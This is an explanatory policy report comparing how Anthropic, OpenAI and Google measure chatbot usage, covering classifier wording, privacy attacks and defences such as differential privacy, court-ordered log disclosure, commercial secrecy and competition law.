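| **Main exclusions** | API requests through other hosts | Business accounts, Codex, under-18s, users who opted out of training | Paid API, Workspace, AI Overviews, Translate, the coding tool Antigravity | Business accounts |
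| **Validation** | Earlier tests of topic clusters, described above | Comparison with human labels on public conversations, in the 2025 study | Artificial conversations, agreement with human raters, human approval of labels | Comparison of task-completion labels with users' ratings, in the first study |
| **Findings** | 93% of chat and Cowork conversations yield an identifiable output, most often an explanation | Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% | AI use appears in occupations with 88% of US employment, but the median occupation with any use has it in only 21% of tasks | People most often want help with gathering information and writing; health leads on mobile phones |
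| **Download** | Monthly aggregates by product | 24 spreadsheets | The report; a small team controls the data | Scores by occupation and activity, from the first study |

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is the easiest of the four to reuse, because its licence allows anyone to adapt the data if they credit the source. It is also the only one with more than two years of monthly figures from one procedure. ATLAS has by far the largest sample in the table for a single fortnight, but outsiders cannot rerun its analysis.

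A large sample does not make up for weak validation. Google used Gemini both to create the artificial conversations and to classify them. A model may more easily classify a conversation that it, or a closely related model, wrote to fit a particular category. The comparisons with human raters are therefore more reassuring. Iscenko and colleagues report that the classifiers did at least as well as human experts in these comparisons.

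The 88% of employment figure covers every occupation in which some AI use appears, whether by most of its workers or very few, so it does not mean that 88% of workers use AI. The 21% figure is a better indication of the depth of use, and only 3% of occupations showed AI use in more than three quarters of their tasks.

### Why the headline figures differ

Companies publish different figures for the share of AI use that is for work. Google reports 14% for its conversational products, and OpenAI reports 32% for September 2026. Anthropic classified about 35% of weekday chat and Cowork conversations as personal, which leaves roughly 65% for work and coursework. Averaging the three figures would not produce a meaningful number.

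Much of the difference probably comes from the products. Google's sample includes AI Mode, which people reach through a search engine and use for things they would otherwise search for. Claude's users are unusually technical. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of its usage, compared with 4% of US employment. All three companies also leave out some or most of the business use they host.

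Another difference is that OpenAI counts messages while Anthropic counts conversations, so they would report different shares even for identical traffic. If 20 work conversations have ten messages each and 80 personal conversations have two each, work is 20% of the conversations but 56% of the messages. Anthropic also has a separate category for coursework, whereas OpenAI's classifier can only label an essay for a university course as work or not work.

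Figures from the same company can also be hard to compare. *How People Use ChatGPT* put non-work messages above 70% in June 2025, so work was below 30%. Signals puts work at 32.2% fifteen months later, at the end of a long decline in its own data. Work use may have fallen and partly recovered, or the two samples may differ. Comparing months within one release is much safer.

The dates of a sample can matter just as much. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used a single week of conversations. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. The June edition uses samples from every day, which show how misleading a single week can be. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

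Google's two-week sample from April included that deadline. Dealings with government and other civic duties made up a share of the conversations almost twenty times as large as their share of Americans' time. Iscenko and colleagues take this as a sign that people turn to AI for bureaucratic tasks that cause a lot of friction. They may well be right, but a sample from October could give a noticeably smaller ratio.

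#### The case of automation

The disagreement that matters most for policy is about automation. Iscenko and colleagues found that attempts to automate a task from end to end make up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as creative design or testing hypotheses. Anthropic's figures are several times higher. The January edition of its index (Anthropic, 2026) counts 45% of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 as automation. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) had found 77% among business customers who use the API.

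The definitions explain a good part of this. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and takes the result ("translate this document"), or mainly returns feedback until the result is right. Its example of the second kind is a person who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Maya did almost exactly that, so Anthropic would probably count the rewriting of her notice as automation. Her request fits Google's "Review and Refinement" category at least as well, and Google does not count that category as automation. OpenAI would label her message "doing", which also covers writing code and drafting reports. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that "doing" is more than twice as common at work as outside it, but this doesn't show how often people hand over a whole task.

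Google's figure also covers only non-routine cognitive work, which makes up almost 65% of the work-related interactions in its data. The rest includes routine tasks, where automation might be more common.

The statistics also depend on which products are included. Among conversations that produced a blog post or an article, Anthropic found a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, an agent that can work by itself for long periods. Google left its coding agent and paid API out of ATLAS, though these are where people are most likely to delegate entire tasks.

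Iscenko and colleagues write that they find no evidence that AI is about to cause massive automation of white-collar work. This is weak reassurance, because their data exclude the products most relevant to the question and cover only two weeks, which is too short to show a trend. Anthropic's higher figures are no better as evidence of job losses. "Translate this document" counts as automation even if a professional translator then spends an hour correcting the result, or if the user would never have paid for a translation.

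A labour ministry could partly solve this by asking each company for the components of its automation figure instead of the total. Anthropic could report instructions and feedback loops separately for each product, and Google could report its routine tasks and its coding agent. The ministry could then apply one definition of "automation" to both companies, though it would still be comparing different users.

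### How the wording of a question distorts the result

Both methods depend on questions that a person writes and a model answers, and a badly written question can make a risk appear where there is none. Suppose a researcher asks of every conversation, "What did the assistant do wrong?" Claude will find something each time. In Maya's case, it might answer that the assistant gave legal advice without credentials. A sample of 10,000 conversations would produce 10,000 reported faults, grouped into clusters.

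Anthropic calls this forcing categorisation. Its appendix gives the deliberately silly example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. Someone who asks for book recommendations might be recorded as disliking running because they seem to prefer sitting down. The error is harder to notice when the facet is about manipulation or distress, because the answers sound plausible. The problem has occurred in practice. Anthropic removed one facet from the results of a study by Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had produced misleading clusters.

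The descriptions of clusters can exaggerate further. Claude writes them under instructions that include the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This makes sense for a safety team that would rather review several false alarms than miss one case of real harm. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, even a minor one. According to Anthropic, it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence". The description also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so the typical conversation is milder than the description suggests.

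The most important remedy is to let the model answer that there is nothing to report. Anthropic recommends an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or a separate classifier that first selects the relevant conversations, so that only those go on to be clustered. It also helps to ask about something observable:

| Question likely to mislead | Better question |
|---|---|
| What did the assistant do wrong? | Did the assistant state something false that the user might act on? Yes, no or cannot tell |
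| How distressed is the user? | Does the user say that they feel distressed? Yes or no |
| What legal risk did the advice create? | Did the user ask about their own legal position? If so, did the assistant suggest checking with a lawyer or an official source? |

Even with a better question, people still need to check the classifier's results. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 conversations (2%) contain a false statement that matters. A classifier that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the others will report 180 + 294 = 474 conversations, or 4.7%. Although the classifier is fairly accurate, its estimate is more than twice the true figure because so many of the conversations it could wrongly flag are harmless. Estimates of rare harms are the most prone to this error, which is why the request about doses of medicine called for reviewers to read random samples of both flagged and unflagged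 conversations.

Researchers can catch some mistakes before they analyse private data. Anthropic first runs outside researchers' questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and lets them revise the wording after seeing the results. Google randomises the order of the possible answers, because language models can favour an option because of its position in the list.

OpenAI publishes its questions, so outsiders can look for such problems themselves. The questions about topic and work activities both allow the answer "unclear", and the topic question also allows "other". The question about whether a message is for work allows only "likely part of work" or "likely not part of work". A message such as "Summarise this article" may give no clue either way, but the model still has to pick one. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many messages are like this, or which answer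 the model tends to pick for them. A third option would show how much of the 32.2% is uncertain.

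## Protecting the people in the data

Most people whose conversations end up in usage statistics thought they were talking in private. Suppose a company gave a labour ministry Maya's conversation about ending Sunday shifts, with her name and the café's removed. If she had mentioned the harbour and the bakery next door, a local reader could probably still identify the café.

Anthropic has written a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and be able to do, for the data it shares with outside researchers. It treats four outcomes as privacy harms:

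- **Identifying a user**, for example by showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude.
- **Inferring a sensitive fact** that the data never state, such as a particular person's illness.
- **Exposing a small group**, such as one local congregation, even if nobody can tell its members apart.
- **Revealing an organisation's plans**, which in Maya's case would be the end of Sunday shifts.

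Learning that many Claude users are looking for jobs is not on the list, because nobody can show that a particular person is among them. How small a group must be to cause concern depends on the subject. Anthropic worries much more about narrowing a cluster to twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship than about narrowing one to twenty people who like swimming.

### Why removing names is not enough

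*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested how much chat histories reveal about users after obvious personal details are removed. It used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who were paid to donate them and stated their age, gender and country. A language model first removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

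The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, where 1 is perfect. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. Most of the information about country and gender was in the first 5% of a history.

The score for country may be too high. The filter did not look for statements about location, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names before the test, so a mention of Lagos may have revealed some users' country. Portuguese also made the Brazilians easy to recognise.

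The model made more errors for some groups than for others. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects, and it identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being in that age group. A company that estimated ages this way would therefore produce poor figures for the age bands in a request like the one about medicine doses.

Someone's country and gender do not identify them, but a combination of ordinary facts can, and a year of conversations contains hundreds of such facts. The law firm Freshfields cites an example from draft European guidelines in which many people in an office may work in finance and many may leave after 8 p.m., but perhaps only one does both.

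### Redaction, summaries, minimum group size and review

Companies usually combine several safeguards, none of which is reliable alone. For ATLAS, Iscenko and colleagues used software that first deleted contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information. The software also replaced the identifiers in Google's logs with new ones that cannot be traced back. It discarded the full text of each conversation after Gemini summarised it, then dropped every cluster with fewer than 10 users.

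That last step is a minimum group size, a rule that suppresses any figure based on too few people. Because 25 conversations could all come from one person, Anthropic also sets a minimum number of accounts. Even a large group offers no protection if all its members share the sensitive fact. For example, a cluster of 40 employees of one recognisable firm asking about redundancy pay would still reveal that the firm may be cutting jobs.

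*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how easily cluster descriptions leak personal details. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted text leaked some of it. Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that looked like an identifier. After these changes, no planted text leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

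The perfect result is limited evidence that the deletion step would protect real users, because the step searched for the same patterns that Mehta had used to create the planted text. Real users reveal who they are in less predictable ways, such as by describing their job and their town. The safest conclusion from the experiment is that a published description should never quote a user.

People can catch some of what software misses. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it with outside researchers, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study for reasons including privacy, quality and safety.

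Subtraction can reveal a figure that a minimum group size was meant to hide. In Anthropic's example, a cluster contains 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The company has suppressed the figure for high frustration, but a reader can work out that it is one conversation.

The same could happen with the request about doses of medicine, under which companies must write "under 20" in place of small figures. Suppose a company does this for users under 13, but has already announced that 96,214 users of all ages had a dose conversation in November. If the figures for the other four age bands add up to 96,207, readers can work out that seven of the users were under 13. The company could hide a second age band or round all its figures, but it would have to check every new table against everything it had published before.

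Anthropic counts a recovered figure as a harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes above. That seems reasonable when the figure refers to seven children in a whole country, but not when all seven live in one village.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published figures, whatever else they know or later find out. The company adds random noise to the figures so that they would look much the same with or without that person's data.

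Let M be the procedure that produces the results, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller value means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, Maya's presence in the data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she was included could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the result. If ε were 5, they could become up to 99.3% sure.

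A common way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a noise value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The scale b is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. If each person adds at most one and ε is 0.1, b is 10. Removing a person then changes the true count by at most one, and the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(1/10), as the definition requires.

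The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × b, or about 14. That is 47% of a count of 30, so the company might easily publish 16 or 44 instead. But it is only 0.05% of a count of 30,000, far less than a classifier's likely error. The noise therefore barely affects national totals, but it may make figures for small towns or very rare harms useless.

#### When one user has many conversations

The company needs to add more noise if it counts conversations instead of users. Suppose one person can have up to 20 conversations about doses in a month. Removing her could lower the count by 20, so b rises to 200 and the standard deviation to about 283. This is still less than 1% of a count of 30,000, but it is almost as large as a count of 300.

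If the company left b at 10, it would protect each conversation with an ε of 0.1, but the person with 20 conversations only with an ε of 2. Someone who was 50% sure that this person was in the data could then become 88% sure. The company could instead include at most three conversations per person, which needs less noise but undercounts the heaviest users. If the decision-maker needs the number of people, the company can avoid the problem by counting users instead of conversations.

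Each additional figure about the same people also weakens their protection. In the request about doses, one person could appear in three user counts a month for three months. If each of the nine counts has an ε of 0.1, the total ε is 0.9. Splitting the counts by age band does not raise this total, because a person belongs to only one band in any month.

A series that continued for five years would contain 180 such counts and have a total ε of 18, which gives a regular user very little protection. To keep the total at 0.9, the company would have to lower ε to 0.005 per count, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 283. Forecasters who need a long series could probably accept that much noise in national figures, but not in local ones.

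### Urania and what it costs

It is harder to protect descriptions of clusters than counts, because a description can repeat what somebody wrote. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google Research that groups conversations in a similar way to Anthropic's but applies differential privacy throughout:

1. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
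2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords and adds noise. Since one conversation can affect five counts, the noise is five times as large as it would be for one.
4. A language model writes the description using only the most frequent keywords.

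*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) emphasises that the model in the last step never receives the conversations. The protection therefore does not depend on a model following an instruction to leave out personal details.

Liu and colleagues measured the loss on a public collection of chatbot conversations by checking how many topics the descriptions still covered. The totals below include an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and another 1 for choosing the list of keywords.

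| ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Even at the strictest setting, ε is fifty times the 0.1 in the example above. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared, but they suspect that the system systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation. If these are mostly rare kinds, the method would be a poor way to discover new risks.

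The descriptions also became vaguer. A conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model acting as judge still chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues think people might notice the missing detail more than the model did.

Google's evidence that Urania protects users better in practice is weak. Liu and colleagues ran it on 100 artificial conversations, sometimes including a sensitive one about health, and tried to detect from the output whether that conversation had been included. Their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a version without noise, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector barely worked on either system, so these scores give little support to Knop and Liu's claim that Urania's protection is significantly stronger.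 The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust Urania, if ε is small.

With more data, an analysis can use a small ε and still produce useful results, because the same amount of noise matters less in a large dataset. Random sampling adds protection because any one conversation will probably be left out. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They kept the total ε to 0.04 and still obtained about 800 clusters, after excluding those with fewer than 50 conversations.

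However, Tucker-Ray and colleagues' privacy guarantee applies to each conversation, not to all of a user's conversations together. For someone with 100 image conversations, it weakens to an ε of 4. Liu and colleagues had already identified user-level protection as an open problem.

Another limitation, according to *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, is that such methods mostly publish noisy counts for one attribute at a time. A health ministry might learn how many conversations concern medicines and how many come from teenagers, but not how many of the teenagers' conversations concern medicines.

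### Cliopatra and the Imperial College audit

Two tests of Anthropic's system in 2026 seem to conflict. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical facts from a local copy of the system. Anthropic also invited experts at Imperial College London to attack its published data, and they did not identify anyone.

Annamalai and colleagues mixed artificial medical conversations, one at a time, with 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection. They assumed an attacker who knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, has a list of 47 possible diseases, and understands how the system works. The attacker can also plant conversations in the data and read the resulting cluster descriptions.

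Without the descriptions, the attacker would guess the disease correctly in 22% of cases. With them, the best attack succeeded in 39% of cases when the copy ran on Claude models and 81% when it ran on Alibaba's Qwen. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description clearly revealed the disease, was right almost every time. This attacker could answer in 65% of cases with Qwen, but only 17% with Claude. The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" therefore comes from running prompts designed for Claude on Qwen.

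The attack also worked less well on larger datasets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diseases extracted with confidence fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even 2% would be serious if the patients were real.

Most worryingly, the language model that checks descriptions for privacy problems before release flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating. A company that uses such a check should not count it as a separate layer of protection.

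Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania. With an ε of 25 and Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against the copy of Anthropic's system. With an ε of 50, they were right 65% of the time with Claude models and 100% of the time with Qwen. Noise therefore helped even at settings that offer little formal protection, but a differentially private system can still leak if ε is large enough.

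For the other test, Anthropic gave Imperial's AI Security and Privacy Lab two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, its threat model, and the clusters from a pilot with outside researchers, which came from about 750,000 conversations. The team found no violation of the threat model, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed the project's own wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

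| Test | Data | What the attacker could do | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | 3,000 artificial conversations | Read descriptions | Leaks in 50 of 52 clusters with quotations, none with safeguards | The safeguards knew what to look for |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 artificial conversations | Read descriptions | 0.53 with noise, 0.58 without | Weak attack |
| Annamalai and colleagues | Artificial medical conversations among 1,000 to 100,000 real ones | Plant conversations and read descriptions | Confident extraction in 2% to 26% of cases with Claude models and five known symptoms | The target was always in the data, and nobody reviewed the output |
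| Anthropic's audit by Imperial | Clusters from about 750,000 real conversations | Read descriptions that staff had reviewed | Nobody identified | The attackers could not plant conversations |

The results are compatible because Imperial's team had no opportunity to plant anything: it received finished clusters from conversations that Anthropic had already collected. Its failure to identify anyone is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to do so just by reading that release, but it is not evidence against the attack in *Cliopatra*.

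#### Are planted conversations a realistic threat?

Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and pass automated and human review.

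Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers who design a study, or people they know, could have this information in advance. They also cite reports that malicious actors already send conversations to Claude in bulk, though they acknowledge that an attack might require millions of them.

Sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study includes one conversation in every 1,000, an attacker can get more planted conversations into the sample by sending more of them, but can't raise the 1 in 1,000 chance that the target's single conversation is included. In the *Cliopatra* experiments, the target's conversation was always included, so an attack on a chosen person in a one-off sampled study would succeed far less often.

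In *Research highlight*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted similarly suggests that Anthropic's system may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because of sampling and partly because Anthropic was not sharing the output publicly. The second reason no longer holds, since Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot in August 2026. Ted mainly objects that Anthropic presented the design as private in itself without properly analyzing what attackers could do.

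A regulator's monthly request would be more vulnerable to attack than a one-off study, because an attacker could know the question and the dates in advance. Asking for counts in fixed categories removes much of this risk, since the results contain no free text that could reveal a disease. An attacker could still plant conversations to push a small group over the minimum size, which is a good reason to add noise to small counts too.

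### Consent and European law

Accepting a chatbot's terms of use is weak consent to appearing in research for a government. Companies differ in what else they require. OpenAI excludes people who have opted out of training from its public datasets. Anthropic's pilot used coding conversations only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models, but Anthropic does not mention such a condition for the ordinary chats.

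People who donate their histories to researchers consent much more clearly, but they cannot consent for everyone they mention, such as Maya's employees or a friend whose illness they describe. Donors may also be unrepresentative. Those in Zaman and Garimella's study were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations.

In the European Union, anonymous data fall outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, so companies have a strong incentive to show that their data qualify. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection regulators, set out three tests. The law firm William Fry summarises them roughly as follows:

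- **No record isolation:** no person's record is unique in the data.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful.

Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests and need further analysis if they fail any of them. A redacted chat history would almost certainly fail the first test, because no two people have the same year of conversations. National counts should usually pass. Anthropic now assesses each release of research data against these tests.

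Whether data counts as anonymous can depend on who receives it. Slaughter and May, another law firm, considers this the most significant change from the regulators' 2014 opinion, which required companies to rule out identification by anyone. Under the draft, the same file could be anonymous for a university but personal for a tax authority that has records to match it against. Data may therefore be harder to anonymize for a government than for a researcher. If the company publishes the file, it may also have to consider what an investigative journalist could find out.

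A company must still tell users who will receive their data. The EDPB cites a case in which the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the authority that deals with failing banks, argued that it did not have to tell people about a recipient who could not identify them. The EU's highest court disagreed, because the data were personal for the SRB when it collected them. A chatbot company that planned to give a ministry logs without names would therefore probably have to tell users about the ministry when it collected their conversations, even if the ministry could not identify anyone.

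### When a court orders disclosure

A court can override a company's promise not to share conversations. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. In 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs. The order covered deleted and temporary chats, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, as Law360 reported.

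On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed. In December, she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In her view, OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was at risk, given that removal and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the logs.

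OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the news organisations and produce only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this too. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

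The protective order probably protects users more than removing their names does, given what Zaman and Garimella could infer from redacted histories. Litigants might one day make similar demands of a ministry that collected logs. If the ministry accepts only counts, it will have no conversations to hand over.

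## Commercial secrecy and other reasons companies withhold data

If a ministry accepts only counts, most of the risk to users is removed, but companies have other reasons to refuse. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the American digital rights group CDT, Nicholas (2024) writes that AI companies hesitate to share usage data even with vetted researchers. Besides privacy, he cites worries about security, reputation, competition and trade secrets. AI companies seem to have said little publicly about why they withhold particular figures, so outsiders mostly have to infer their reasons.

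### Showing rivals where the demand is

If a company that hosts models reports that requests from law firms have tripled in a year, mostly in northern Italy, a rival could pursue those customers without paying to discover the demand. The first company may have spent a lot of money discovering it. Conversation logs could reveal even more. Nicholas notes that a competitor could use a system's outputs to recreate the product much more cheaply. This objection doesn't apply to counts, which contain no outputs.

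OpenAI's public datasets give shares and rankings but no totals, which is consistent with this concern. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* replies that Anthropic shared usage data in its Economic Index without losing its competitive advantage. It gives no evidence for this, and Anthropic chose which figures to release, so the example shows at most that some usage data is safe to publish. Stein and colleagues add that limited publication may benefit the economy by encouraging competition, but this is unlikely to reassure the company that found the Italian lawyers, which would face that competition.

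Delaying publication is a better answer. The figure for Italian law firms would be much less useful to a rival after a year, and the regulator could still receive it immediately and publish it later. But outside researchers, who might notice an error or a new risk, would also have to wait.

The company could also report a broad band, such as "10 to 20 million requests". But its volume could then grow by 73%, from 11 million to 19 million, without changing the published figure. Bands are therefore adequate for deciding which sectors deserve attention, but poor for forecasting.

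### Promises to business customers

A supplier that breaks its business customers' expectation of confidentiality may lose them. Apple made a similar argument to an American court when it supported Meta's attempt to keep an agreement between the two companies sealed. It said that disclosure "may result in competitive harm to Apple, as it reveals confidential contract terms" (Fortune, 2024). A bank could object on much the same grounds if usage figures revealed that it had started using AI to handle complaints.

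Totals for a whole sector usually hide individual customers, but not when one customer dominates the sector, as a national railway might. Readers would then know whose requests make up most of the total. Whoever publishes the figures therefore has to check how much of each total comes from any one customer, as well as from any one AI company. A host could also add an exception for aggregate statistics to its contracts, but existing customers would have to agree to the change.

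### Lawsuits and the cost of going first

When OpenAI published its estimates of mental health crises among ChatGPT users, the Australian Psychological Society turned them into a headline about one million users in distress. Publishing the estimates exposed OpenAI to a headline that nobody could have written about a competitor that had published nothing.

Figures on harm can also become evidence in court. The plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit over social media and children cite Meta's own research. According to The Markup's *We're Basically Pushers* (2026), their brief alleges that Meta researchers found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1%, and that Meta published only the 3.1% and described it as an upper bound.

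A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to measure such things. But withholding the higher figure also created a legal risk for Meta, because part of the plaintiffs' complaint is that Meta concealed it. If Meta had published both figures, the plaintiffs could not have made that accusation, although they would have had the 55% figure sooner.

Publishing first does the most harm to a company that looks hard for problems. Suppose two companies each run a chatbot, and 0.2% of each chatbot's users show signs of crisis. One company's classifier detects 90% of these users and the other's detects 30%. Ignoring false alarms, the first company reports a rate of 0.18% and the second 0.06%, so the rate appears three times as high at the more careful company.

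A disclosure duty that binds all competitors would end the disadvantage of disclosing alone. Stein and colleagues also expect it to produce broader coverage than voluntary cooperation, which depends on goodwill and may skew which companies provide the most information. However, a duty would still penalise the more careful company in the example unless it set common definitions and required every company to check its classifier against human reviewers. It also would not cover companies outside the country's jurisdiction.

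#### Keeping the figures confidential by law

Another way to address fears of lawsuits and bad press is to give the data to a statistical agency that must by law protect each company's figures. Many countries already protect business survey data this way. The protection is incomplete, because a court might still order the company to produce its own copy. Statistical agencies also usually cannot pass one company's figures to a regulator that might penalise it, which limits how the government can use the data.

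The public may be worse off if a safety regulator promises secrecy. Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality has led to conflicts of interest between commercial activity and public safety in other industries, citing research on medicines and weedkillers. Suppose a regulator learns in confidence that one chatbot often gives children the wrong dose of a medicine. It can't warn parents without breaking its promise, and it may hesitate to upset a company whose cooperation it needs. If it does nothing, nobody else will know. The regulator should promise confidentiality for commercial details such as sales volumes, but reserve the right to publish evidence of serious harm.

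### Staff time

The request about doses of medicine would require two reviewers to read 2,000 conversations each. At two minutes per conversation, this would take them about 133 hours in total. If 20 countries sent similar requests with different definitions, the company would need about 2,700 hours for the reviews alone, well over a year's work for one person.

Governments could save much of this time by agreeing on one set of definitions, although the company would still need to check samples in several languages. Cost is also a weaker reason for the largest companies to withhold data. OpenAI already classifies a million messages a month for its public datasets, so adding a question should cost it relatively little.

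Small companies have a better case for withholding data. A government could exempt them, as the EU reserves its strictest rules for online platforms with more than 45 million users. But an exemption would leave out a companion app with 300,000 lonely users, who may be at greater risk than the average user of a large chatbot. The government could instead pay for small companies' reporting. This might also improve the data, since Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

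### When sharing data harms competition

Companies could pool their figures themselves, but competition law limits what competitors may tell each other. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities, explains how such exchanges can help firms coordinate. To coordinate, firms need to reach a common understanding, notice when someone departs from it, and retaliate, all of which are easier with good data on rivals.

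For example, suppose two hosts tacitly divide the market, with one selling to hospitals and the other to banks. If they exchange weekly volumes by sector, the first host will soon notice when the second starts selling to hospitals, and can respond by offering discounts to banks. The second host may never try to sell to hospitals because it expects this response.

Publishing commercial data can raise prices even when it is meant to increase competition. Denmark once published the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, with that aim. Average prices for the reported grades rose by 15–20% within a year, and Denmark later dropped the reporting requirement.

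Sharing AI usage data should usually carry less risk of collusion than sharing concrete prices. The OECD considers the risk lower when products differ and demand is unpredictable, which seems true of AI, but higher when there are few suppliers and entry is expensive, which is true of the most capable models. The risk also depends on what the data measures. Hosts could use volumes by sector to divide a market, but a competitor would learn almost nothing about what to charge or where to sell from the share of users who mention suicidal plans.

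#### The loss of clear rules in the United States

American companies used to have a fairly simple test. WilmerHale's *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (2026) describes the "safety zones" that the Justice Department and the FTC created in 1996. The agencies would generally accept an exchange of prices or wages if it met these conditions:

- A third party managed it.
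- At least five companies contributed, and none supplied more than 25% of the weighted data behind a figure.
- The figures concealed what any one company charged or paid.
- The data were more than three months old.

The policy covered health care, but Linklaters' *Eerie exchanges* notes that companies in many other industries relied on it. The agencies withdrew it in 2023, and the Justice Department called it "overly permissive". In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that they were still working on a replacement in July 2026. European guidance is current but less definite than before. The EU's 2010 guidelines presumed that a company's data were historic after one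 year, while under the 2023 version this depends on the market, for instance on how long contracts last.

A cautious lawyer therefore has good reason to advise an American AI company against joining a data pool. AI companies have also made officials suspicious by seeking a broad exemption from antitrust law (the US term for competition law) so that they could slow down AI development together. The Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view of that request. A pool of usage statistics should be easier to defend than that exemption, because the companies would not have to agree on how they develop or sell their models.

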